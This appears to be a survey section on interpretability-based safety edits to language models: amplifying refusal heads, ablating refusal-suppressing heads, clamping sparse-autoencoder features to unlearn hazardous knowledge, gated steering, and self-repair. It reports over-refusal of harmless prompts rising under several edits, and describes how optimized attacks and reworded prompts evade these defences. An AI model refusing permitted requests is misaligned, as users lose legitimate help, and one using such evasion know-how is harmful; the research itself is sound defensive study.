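Scaling components by constant factors chosen by hand can work when it strengthens the right ones. Chu and colleagues amplify parts of the model that support refusal. Hard ablation has no equivalent, because removing those parts makes a model less safe. When the team zeroed the top 1% of these components in Llama-3-8B, the share of safe responses under attack fell from 75% to 2%.

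Chu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of component. Harmful detection heads attend more to a word when it makes a request harmful. To find these heads, the researchers used 51 pairs of prompts that differ in such a word and measured the extra attention it receives from the last token. Refusal heads write vectors that point along the refusal direction, which is the average difference in the residual stream between responses to the harmful prompts and responses to the harmless ones. Safety neurons also write vectors that point along this direction.

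Amplifying the best combination of components for each model, with the change written permanently into the weights, raised the average share of safe responses across six models from 43.2% to 69.7%. The reported average loss on four accuracy tests was 1.7%. (Averaging the results for individual models gives slightly different figures, 70.7% safe responses and a 2.0-point loss.) These safety figures come from new attacks optimized against the edited models. The same combinations gave about 86% safe responses against attacks optimized on the original models, so an attacker with access to the new weights can undo part of the gain.

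The improvement varied widely. Llama-3-8B went from 77% to 98%, while Guanaco-7B, the least safe model at the start, went only from 10% to 18%. Amplification can strengthen an existing refusal signal, and Guanaco may have had little to strengthen. Over-refusal rose in five of the six models, by 6.5 to 16.7 points, and fell by 5.2 points in Llama-2-7B.

The useful range of scaling factors was narrow. The next table shows the percentage of safe responses when the top 3% of detection heads and the top 3% of refusal heads were scaled by the same factor, with neurons unchanged. The attacks were optimized on the original models.

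| Factor | Llama-3 | Llama-2 | Mistral | Guanaco | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 72 | 55 | 40 | 6 | 27 | 53 |
| 2 | 99 | 85 | 84 | 28 | 54 | 94 |
| 3 | 86 | 5 | 68 | 59 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Doubling helped every model, but tripling left three of them far less safe than before. At a factor of 4, five models were much worse than the originals and Guanaco was no better. Tripling the detection heads while only doubling the refusal heads also cut Qwen3's score on MMLU, a test of general ability, from 72.6 to 43.5. Researchers who try only two or three scaling factors can therefore easily miss the range that works, or mistake a lucky value for a robust method.

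Amplifying more components can also reduce safety. In Llama-3, amplifying both kinds of attention head gave 89% safe responses against a stronger attack, but amplifying the safety neurons as well lowered this to 27%.

Successful amplification also doesn't prove that the components work together as described. Chu and colleagues tested the proposed link between detection heads and refusal heads by swapping the detection heads' outputs between harmful and harmless prompts. Putting the harmless outputs into a harmful run closed 20% to 35% of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution in five models, but only 0.7% in Llama-3. Yet doubling the detection heads' outputs alone raised Llama-3's safe responses from 72% to 97%, so these heads must influence its answers mostly through something other than the refusal heads.

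### Heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, can have attention heads that make refusal less likely. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe to estimate from the residual stream how likely a model is to refuse. In several poorly aligned models, the estimate stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Those tokens are a fixed marker that closes the reasoning, and the estimate does not drop there on harmless prompts. Attention heads must therefore carry the difference to these positions from earlier text.

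Yin and colleagues measured each head's direct effect on the probe's estimate by passing that head's output through the probe on its own. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered the estimate strongly. Suppressing 3% of heads brought attack success below 10%. Before suppression, two of the models, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 and 8 billion parameters, had attack success rates of 31% to 32% on direct harmful requests and of 38% and 19% on disguised ones.

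This result comes from removing heads, although it can look like evidence for soft reweighting because the method, which Yin and colleagues call "scaling-down ablation", multiplies a head's output by a factor. In the reported runs, that factor is 0. The method also rescales the output to keep its overall size stable, which probably strengthens whatever the remaining heads write. It is best seen as hard ablation with a correction to prevent the text from breaking down. Even with this correction, Yin and colleagues tested generated answers with only 1% and 3% of heads removed, because removing more could make the output collapse. It is unknown whether halving the same heads' outputs would preserve some of the benefit.

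They did not recommend the edit as a repair, because a head's output can serve several tasks, later layers can compensate for its loss, and changing a model's internals requires special software. Like Park and colleagues, they moved from changing heads to training weights, though here the heads played no part in the training. They fine-tuned on the 700 examples, out of about 40,000, in which the refusal estimate dropped most between the reasoning and the answer. In the two distilled models, this reduced attack success to between 3% and 6% and lowered scores on a difficult knowledge test by 1.0 and 0.7 points. Training on the whole set reduced attack success to between 1% and 2.5%, but lowered the test scores by 2.0 and 2.5 points.

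## Suppressing learned features and acting only when needed

Most heads and neurons serve several purposes, so weakening one to suppress a behavior also weakens others. One way to avoid this is to edit learned features, which ideally represent one concept each. Another is to intervene only on inputs where the unwanted behavior is likely. Several recent methods do both.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits the stream

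A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder multiplies the stream vector h by a matrix, adds a constant, and turns small or negative results into zeros. This gives the feature values f₁, f₂ and so on. The decoder multiplies each value by that feature's fixed vector v and adds up the products, so that

h = constant + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + ε

where ε is the reconstruction error, the part of the stream that the features miss. Training keeps ε small while penalizing active features. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, a common form of the penalty rewards smaller feature values even when the same features stay active. Whatever those values leave out ends up in ε.

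Substituting the decoded stream for the original would discard ε, which is why it is better to add only the change to the original stream. If a feature's value goes from f to f', the edited stream is

h' = h + (f' − f)·v

In a small example, the stream has three numbers, and the autoencoder has two features and no constant. Feature 1 responds to virology and has v₁ = (1, 0, 0) and a value of 4. Feature 2 responds to exam questions and has v₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and a value of 5. The decoder produces (4, 3, 4), but the real stream is (4.5, 3, 3.8), so ε = (0.5, 0, −0.2).

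| New value of feature 1 | Decoded stream substituted | Only the change added |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (unchanged) | (4, 3, 4) | (4.5, 3, 3.8) |
| 2 (halved) | (2, 3, 4) | (2.5, 3, 3.8) |
| 0 (zeroed) | (0, 3, 4) | (0.5, 3, 3.8) |
| −20 (clamped) | (−20, 3, 4) | (−19.5, 3, 3.8) |

Replacing a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction alters the residual stream even when the target feature keeps its value, because the reconstruction is imperfect. It is now standard practice to add only the change produced by editing the feature to the original activations, which preserves the reconstruction error. For example, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) keeps this error in every intervention, whether it zeroes a feature or sets it to its average.

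The drawback is that the leftover error ε may contain some of what the edit was supposed to remove. In the example, zeroing leaves 0.5 in the virology direction. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) found that a behavior can survive the suppression of its features, mostly in ε.

In the general formula, clamping a feature to −20 means g = 0 and b = −20v. This removes the feature's signal, like any hard ablation, but also adds a large vector in the opposite direction. The encoder never outputs negative values, so later layers may rarely have received such an input.

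### Is zeroing enough?

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) made an early attempt to suppress hazardous knowledge this way. They used the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. In one case study, they edited a Gemma-2B feature that responds to text about natural selection and adaptation, then asked the model a question about antibiotic resistance in bats.

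Zeroing the feature made no noticeable difference, and the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. Clamping it to −5 changed little. The probability began to fall between −10 and −15, and at about −20 the model chose a wrong answer with a probability above 0.99. The feature's highest value in the WMDP text was about 11, so the clamp needed nearly twice that magnitude to produce the wrong answer. Clamping as low as −30 did not reduce scores on unrelated questions.

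One likely reason is that other features, or ε, carry the same information. Removing one source then changes nothing, as with the two heads that mask each other's effects, while setting the feature to a large negative value can outweigh the remaining sources. But a large change in any direction might also disrupt the answer, in which case the feature would be useful only for detecting biology questions.

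Farrell and colleagues tested whether the direction mattered by pushing along a random feature's vector whenever the selected feature was active. In Gemma-2-2B it did matter, as random vectors suppressed much less knowledge and damaged performance on ordinary text more. In the older Gemma-2B, random vectors worked about as well as the selected features' own vectors.

Zeroing can have an effect when it covers enough features. Tiwari and colleagues changed up to 27% of true-or-false answers by ablating groups of features. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) reports that zeroing large sets of features changed refusal behavior, although no single feature controlled refusal by itself and zeroing the largest sets made the text incoherent. For suppressing hazardous knowledge with a small number of features, though, the evidence favors negative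 clamping.

### Effects and side effects of clamping

By clamping several features at once, Farrell and colleagues could suppress much of the WMDP knowledge, but the side effects were similar to or larger than those of RMU, a fine-tuning method that scrambles the model's internal state on hazardous text. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) suspected that the clamps were being applied too often. Feature values were rarely exactly zero, so a rule that clamps every positive value also acts on weak, irrelevant activity. They raised the threshold slightly and tested two versions of the clamp on Gemma-2-2B. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

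| Method | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp the 5 selected features to −300 | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| If any of 10 features is active, clamp a refusal feature to −500 | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Both versions suppressed more than RMU but, unlike RMU, lost some general knowledge. The low score in the last row probably comes from disruption rather than refusal, because a negative value should push the model away from refusing. This version also produced gibberish when Khoriaty and colleagues attacked it with optimized text.

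Luo and colleagues asked whether editing features is more precise than steering, which adds or subtracts a single direction in the residual stream. In Gemma-2-9B, zeroing features at one layer had more effect per unit of disturbance than steering at every layer, but less than steering at that same layer alone. Zeroing also impaired some of the model's abilities at high strength. Steering preserved abilities better when the goal was to add refusal, the change a safety team would usually want. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, editing features kept a large advantage, but Luo and colleagues compared it only with steering at every layer.

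Features may be more useful for detection than for editing. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses them in image generators to find the patches that contain an unwanted concept, then replaces those patches with others from the same image. This keeps the activations within their normal range, whereas a clamp of −300 probably pushes them outside it.

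### Checking the whole prompt first

A clamp that reacts to single tokens can fire on one stray word in a harmless text. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* adds a check on the whole prompt. The method selects about 20 features that are much more active on hazardous text than on ordinary text. It then measures the share of the prompt's tokens on which at least one of these features is active. The clamps run only if this share exceeds a threshold, usually the 95th percentile of the shares measured on ordinary text.

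The paper tested this on Gemma-2-2B, using only questions that the original model answered correctly in every order of the answer choices. Each method ran at the setting that suppressed the most hazardous knowledge while keeping at least 99% of general accuracy, so the loss of general accuracy was roughly equal across methods. The paper's method reduced accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 100% to 29.6%, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for Farrell and colleagues' method.

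Much of the benefit comes from the check. Without it, strongly clamping features chosen the same way also removed the hazardous knowledge but lowered general accuracy. In a second test, on news articles, the gated method cut recall of facts from the targeted articles by 98.5% and knowledge from the other articles by 4.2%. The model's ability to reproduce the targeted text word for word fell by only 44%.

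### Conditional activation steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced CAST, which uses a stored direction as the detector. It adds a vector to the stream instead of scaling a component, but the same gate could just as well switch g from 1 to 0.2 or to 0. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect harmful and harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful ones and paired each with a harmless instruction.
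2. Average the stream over each prompt's tokens, center the averages, and find the direction in which they vary most. This is the condition vector c, and each layer has its own.
3. Build a refusal vector v in a similar way, from instructions followed by the opening words of a refusal or of a compliant answer.
4. Search for the layer and threshold θ that best separate the harmful training prompts from the harmless ones.
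5. For each new input, compute the cosine similarity between the stream h and its projection onto c. If it passes the threshold, add α·v to the stream, where α sets the strength. Otherwise change nothing.

Suppose c = (1, 0) and θ = 0.5. A stream of (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0), and the similarity is 9/(5 × 3) = 0.6, so the intervention pushes the model toward refusal. A stream of (7, 24) has a similarity of 0.28, so it is left unchanged. The published version also applies a nonlinear function to the projection. The search in step 4 can also reverse the comparison, as in Hermes 2 Pro, where the intervention ran when the similarity was below 0.048.

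CAST raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusal of harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Later results were less consistent. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, compared CAST with ungated steering on six models and five kinds of harm. Some of their results for crime are below, with the refusal rate for harmful prompts before each slash and the rate for harmless prompts after it.

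| Model | Original | Steering on every input | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.2% / 1.2% | 84.6% / 25.0% | 81.8% / 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.4% / 0.6% | 75.2% / 47.2% | 41.2% / 0.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.4% / 1.4% | 65.4% / 48.6% | 65.4% / 48.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.6% / 0.8% | 87.2% / 49.6% | 79.4% / 19.0% |

The gate worked very well in the 8B Llama. In the 3B model, it seems to have missed most harmful prompts. In the 1B model, the results match ungated steering exactly, which suggests the gate never closed.

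CAST's gate is hard, meaning the intervention runs at full strength or not at all. A soft gate scales the intervention by a detector's score. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) compared CAST with a soft gate called DSAS, allowing each the same loss of general ability, and found neither clearly better. In Gemma-3 4B, the share of toxic continuations fell from 6.52% to 3.70% with CAST and 3.52% with DSAS. In Qwen-3 1.7B, it fell from 6.42% to 3.56% with CAST and 4.06% with DSAS.

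Deciding separately whether to change each number in the stream made a larger difference. Fereidouni and colleagues changed a number only if it reliably distinguished toxic from non-toxic text and its current value was more typical of the toxic examples. With these checks, toxicity in Gemma-3 fell to 2.14% under the hard gate and 0.48% under the soft one.

### Training gates to open or close

Training can also determine which components to keep. In this line of work, each gate has the same value for every input, so the final result is a form of pruning. A choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient, so training uses a soft gate, such as g = σ(α), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and α is now trainable. A penalty λ·g discourages keeping the gate open.

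If a head lowers the loss by 0.30·g and λ = 0.10, the total changes by (0.10 − 0.30)·g = −0.20·g, so training pushes g toward 1. If the head lowers the loss by only 0.02·g, the total changes by +0.08·g, so training pushes g toward 0. If a head's benefit is not proportional to g, the gate can settle between 0 and 1. The function σ also never reaches exactly 0.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) dealt with both problems in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*. They add random noise to the gate during training, stretch its range to −0.1 to 1.1, and clip the result to between 0 and 1. The penalty is the probability that the gate is above zero, whatever its size. Here α is again the trainable number, and the noise setting is 0.5.

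| α | Gate after training | Penalty (probability of being above zero) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.14 |
| −1 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.99 |

Lowering α from 3 to 1 reduces the penalty by only 0.09, so the penalty does little to close a gate that is well open. Lowering α from 0 to −3 reduces the penalty by 0.63, so a half-open gate on a component of little use tends to close completely.

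Nam and colleagues train their head gates twice, once with a small push toward 1 and once with a small push toward 0. The gate of a head that matters for the task ends up at the same value both times, while the gate of an irrelevant head moves in the direction it is pushed. However, the labels were unstable. Over ten training runs, 84% of heads were labeled helpful or harmful at least once, but few were in every run.

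*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) uses on/off gates to remove heads that a model doesn't need to predict ordinary text. Each gate is 0 or 1 in the forward pass, but the gradient is computed as if it were σ(α). The objective penalizes open gates and any rise in loss above the original model's.

In GPT-2-XL, this closed 729 of 1,200 heads, and perplexity on text from the same collection improved from 10.08 to 9.16. The number of training passages that the model recited word for word fell from 5,540 to 473, although the objective did not target memorization. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads reduced recitation to 330 passages but raised perplexity to 147. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro caution that the lower count does not guarantee privacy, since other prompts or sampling methods may still recover the passages.

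### False alarms when harmful inputs are rare

Gates that react to the input look best on test sets with similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. If only 1% of 100,000 inputs are harmful, a gate that catches 80% of these and fires on 2% of harmless inputs would fire on 800 harmful inputs and 1,980 harmless ones.

| | Gate fires | Gate stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful inputs | 800 | 200 |
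| 99,000 harmless inputs | 1,980 | 97,020 |

Of the 2,780 interventions, 71% affect harmless inputs. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, which is about what a 95th-percentile threshold implies, 86% of interventions would affect harmless inputs. At least half the interventions would be justified only if the false-alarm rate were about 0.8% or lower.

Even so, the gate can be well worth having. At the rates that Kasliwal and colleagues measured for crime in Llama-3.1-8B, ungated steering would refuse 424 more harmful inputs than the original model, but also 23,562 more harmless ones. CAST would refuse nearly as many additional harmful inputs (396) and only 594 additional harmless ones.

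Most interventions affect harmless inputs, so the choice between soft and hard still matters when a gate limits intervention to flagged inputs. A forced refusal withholds the whole answer, while damping a few components may do it little harm. False alarms can also affect the same users repeatedly. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) traced one false alarm to a feature that may encode an assertive way of opening an answer, common in its cybersecurity training text, rather than knowledge about cybersecurity.

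### Missed detections

A gate adds a way to fail that an always-on intervention doesn't have. If it misses a harmful input, the model behaves exactly as it did before. Let H be the share of harmful inputs that the gate catches, and r the share of the behavior that survives when the intervention runs. The share that survives overall is

(1 − H) + H·r

With H = 0.8 and r = 0.1, this is 0.28. Even perfect removal, with r = 0, leaves 0.20 of the behavior. Always-on damping that leaves 15% of the behavior would suppress more than any intervention that uses this gate, though it would also affect all 99,000 harmless inputs.

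Lowering the threshold catches more harmful inputs but causes more false alarms. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, thresholds above the 95th percentile let more hazardous questions through, and thresholds below the 90th did more damage to general knowledge. The hit rate on a test set may also be too optimistic, because attackers can keep rewording a request until it no longer triggers the clamp. *CRISP* (2025) points out that changes made only during inference, such as a gated clamp, leave the knowledge in the weights. Khoriaty and colleagues consider their method suitable only for models whose weights are not public.

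## How the rest of the model compensates

The interventions described so far directly change only selected components, and the components after them can restore part of the suppressed behavior. This self-repair happens within a single forward pass. Later layers receive an altered residual stream and so write something different to it, although their weights stay the same. The effect stops when the intervention does. Unlike relearning, self-repair requires no further training, so it weakens an edit from the first prompt onward. Soft reweighting would have a real advantage if damping components caused less self-repair than removing them, relative to the size of the change.

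### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

The first detailed account of self-repair comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. The paper traced how the model picks the right name to end a short sentence. For example, if Mary and John visit a store and John then hands a drink to someone, the missing name must be "Mary". The model's score was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name, and it averaged 3.56.

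Three late heads, the name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three with averages from similar sentences about unrelated people. To their surprise, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the name. The researchers called the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the ablation "backup name movers". In the intact model, only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two copy both names equally and two favor the wrong name, so their normal behavior would not have identified them as backups.

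*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same takeover on a different set of sentences. Removing the three name movers lowered the score only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct effect rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Ablating the name movers alone would therefore greatly understate how much the model depends on this group of heads.

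### Copy suppression

Self-repair can also come from heads that stop opposing an answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one such head, L10H7 in GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This mechanism explains 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

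In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers predict a name that has already appeared, so L10H7 lowers the logit of "Mary". Once the name movers are ablated, L10H7 has less of a prediction to suppress, so it lowers the logit less. L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, accounted for 39% of the self-repair among later attention heads. The backup heads, by contrast, attend more to a name after the ablation than they do when the name movers are copying it.

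Heads that suppress a prediction can also compensate for one another. Ablating L10H7 leaves more of the unwanted prediction in the residual stream, and L11H10 then suppresses it more strongly. If an edit removes heads that hold back refusal, other heads that do the same job could compensate in a similar way.

### The Hydra effect in a larger model

McGrath and colleagues looked for compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effect of every later layer changed.

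In the worked examples, one later attention layer contributed much more after the ablation, a takeover called the Hydra effect, while the other attention layers barely changed. Some late neuron blocks that had been lowering the logit of the model's top answer also lowered it less. For ablations at the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The neuron blocks' share of the response grew with the depth of the ablated layer and was almost all of it at layer 23.

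Compensation was also larger on prompts where the removed layer had a larger direct effect. At layer 23, that effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts. This suggests a proportional response, but every ablation in the study was complete, so it doesn't show what happens when a layer loses only half its output.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, which trains a model to work with some of its parts switched off. Chinchilla 7B's developers trained it without dropout, so dropout can't be a necessary cause. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes another explanation, based on a theoretical result that gradient descent tends to spread predictive power over several components when training data has a hierarchical structure. Some components can then make up for the loss of another.

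### Measuring repair on ordinary text

Names and facts are narrow tests. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on general text, using models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families and up to a million tokens per model. Their measure compares what happens to the logit of the correct next token with what the head's own write would predict:

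self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose a head's direct effect on the logit is 0.5, and ablation reduces it to about zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up for 60% of the loss. If the logit falls by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2. Rushing and Nanda regard this as breakage, because later components now work less well.

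On average, these models partly compensated for the removal of many heads in their later layers. But for the same head, self-repair ranged from almost none on some tokens to more than the head's original direct effect on others, where removing the head improved the prediction. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relation between that effect and the result of ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have one clear mechanism. This variation matters as much as the average for a safety edit, because an attacker can search for prompts on which the repair is strongest.

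### Repair through normalization

Part of the repair requires no later head or neuron to respond at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream. The new divisor S' is then smaller, and every remaining contribution counts for more. For a head whose output affects only the final stream, Rushing and Nanda derive

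change in the logit = (S/S' − 1)·(original logit) + (S/S')·(change in direct effect)

If the original logit is 12, a direct effect falls from 0.5 to zero, and the ratio S/S' is 1.02, then the first term is 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets almost half of the loss. The same factor multiplies all the logits, so it also widens the gaps between them, and a gap of 10 between two tokens grows by 0.2.

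The formula can be extended to damping, although Rushing and Nanda tested only full replacement. If halving the head's output moves the divisor about half as far, the ratio is 1.01 and the logit changes by 0.12 − 0.25 = −0.13. Normalization again offsets nearly half of the direct loss of 0.25. It also offsets part of an amplification. If doubling the head's output gives a ratio of 0.98, the logit rises by 0.25 rather than 0.5.

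The size of this effect depends on the replacement value. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens on which the head had the largest direct effect. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across models and layers, normalization offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. That figure is rough because they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

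Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor at its original value. The second option is useful in an experiment but awkward in a deployed model, because the model would also have to run without the edit on every input to get the original divisor.

### Neurons that cancel earlier outputs

Rushing and Nanda also traced repair to neurons that normally cancel part of an earlier attention head's output. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

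| g for the head | Head adds | Neuron adds | Total | Loss from the head alone | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.35 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The actual loss after removal is 0.3 instead of 1.0, so 70% of the loss appears to have been repaired, although nothing has taken over the head's function. The middle row extrapolates this result to damping. If the neuron responds in proportion to the head, 70% of the smaller loss is also repaired.

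A few neurons can do much of the compensating. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Llama-7B and examined the 11,008 neurons of the final block. On more than 40% of the tokens where the head mattered most, a single neuron offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect. But different neurons compensated on different prompts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of tokens. Removing a fixed list of such neurons along with the head would therefore miss much of the compensation.

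### The dose law

Complete ablation can't show whether a later component responds in proportion to a loss or switches on once the loss is large enough. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, distinguished between these possibilities by varying the strength of the change. They asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The tests used 478 to 598 pairs per model, all of which the model had judged correctly.

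In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call them the core. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the current prompt, a' its activation on the opposite prompt, and v the value an experimenter sets it to. The dose λ is defined by

m = (a + a')/2

Δ = a' − a

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts, so it no longer distinguishes true from false, and a dose of −1 gives it the value from the opposite prompt.

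Next, they measured the contribution E of each later unit at several doses. A unit here is a neuron, one number in a head's output, or a fixed combination of such numbers. To find E, they gave the unit the value it takes on the opposite prompt, with the core disturbed to the same degree there, and recorded how far the score for the right verdict fell. A positive E means that the unit supports the right verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. For doses from −1 to 1, the results fit a straight line:

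E = own + γλ

The term "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the unit's response to the core. A unit with negative γ contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. A unit with positive γ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on and so contributes less as that signal weakens.

One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has an own value of −1.78 on true statements and a γ of −1.16. The fitted line gives these contributions:

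| Dose λ | E |
|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | −2.94 |
| 0.5 | −2.36 |
| 0 (halfway) | −1.78 |
| −1 (opposite prompt) | −0.62 |

The neuron opposes the right verdict throughout, but its contribution rises by 1.16 when the core's dose drops from 1 to 0. This happens because the neuron was already opposing the core's signal and now has less to oppose. An ordinary ablation study would record the rise as compensation, even though no backup mechanism has switched on.

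Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose write vectors raise or lower the logits of words about truth and falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ elsewhere in the models.

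To test the law, they fitted each line to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict those at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was 9% of a unit's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A slightly curved line through the same three points predicted better, so the response is smooth and close to proportional but not exactly straight. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the law no longer holds.

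The model's weights partly predict the strength of the response, without anyone having to run the model. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector the core writes to the stream with the weights each later unit uses to read from it. Units whose weights aligned better with the vector tended to have a larger γ, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This comparison can rank candidates, but it doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays, and it misses responses that work by changing where a head attends. Alignment also correlates with a unit's ordinary contribution about as well as it does with γ, so the comparison may simply identify units that matter for the verdict.

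### One mechanism or several

Ahmad and colleagues present standing opposition as the single explanation that Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely to exist. This account explains some of the noise. An ordinary ablation sets v without regard to the pair of prompts, so each pair receives a different dose. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements gives, with roughly equal probability, a dose near 1, which changes almost nothing, or a dose near −1, which reverses the signal. It is hard to say how much of the noise in general text this explains, because most passages there have no natural opposite from which to compute a dose.

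Estimates of normalization's contribution differ widely. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that it could explain at most 4.5% of the response in the three neurons they examined, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. But Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's activation with another value, which doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm, and they accept that normalization matters when an experimenter deletes a component. Damping a component toward zero will usually reduce the norm too, so Rushing and Nanda's study is the better guide to normalization's role in soft reweighting.

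Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads that come after two of the name movers in GPT-2 Small. Seven followed the dose law, all with a negative γ, and five of those seven were known backup heads. L10H7 responded most strongly, with a γ of −0.89, seven times the next largest. An eighth head, L11H10, gave a curved response that became nearly straight once the experimenters controlled L10H7 along with the name movers. These results fit Gong and colleagues' finding that the backup heads, despite their name, already contributed 0.57 before the ablation. A head with a negative γ can still support the right answer, as long as its support grows when the name movers weaken.

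Apart from this check on ten heads, the evidence for the law comes from one True/False task and one answer token. Ahmad and colleagues also don't rule out components that are silent in the intact model and respond only to an ablation. So far, standing opposition seems to explain copy suppression and the canceling neurons well and may explain many backup heads, while normalization seems to be a separate mechanism.

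### What scaling does to the dose

Ahmad and colleagues apply their formula to zero, mean and resample ablation, but it also covers soft reweighting. Scaling sets v = g·a, and the definitions of m and Δ give a = m − Δ/2. Substituting both into the formula for the dose gives

λ = g + (1 − g)·2m/Δ

Suppose the activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m = 3. For the true statement, Δ = 2 − 4 = −2 and 2m/Δ = −3. For the false statement, Δ = 2 and 2m/Δ = 3.

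| Change | True statement: new activation | Dose | False statement: new activation | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Halved toward zero | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Set to zero | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Halved toward the midpoint | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Set to the midpoint | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Halving the 4 gives 2, the neuron's activation for the opposite statement, so a factor of 0.5 is not a mild change for this neuron. Zeroing the 4 moves the activation to the wrong side of the midpoint, three times as far away as it was originally. Zeroing the 2 also triples its distance from the midpoint but keeps it on the correct side, so the core's signal on that prompt becomes three times as strong.

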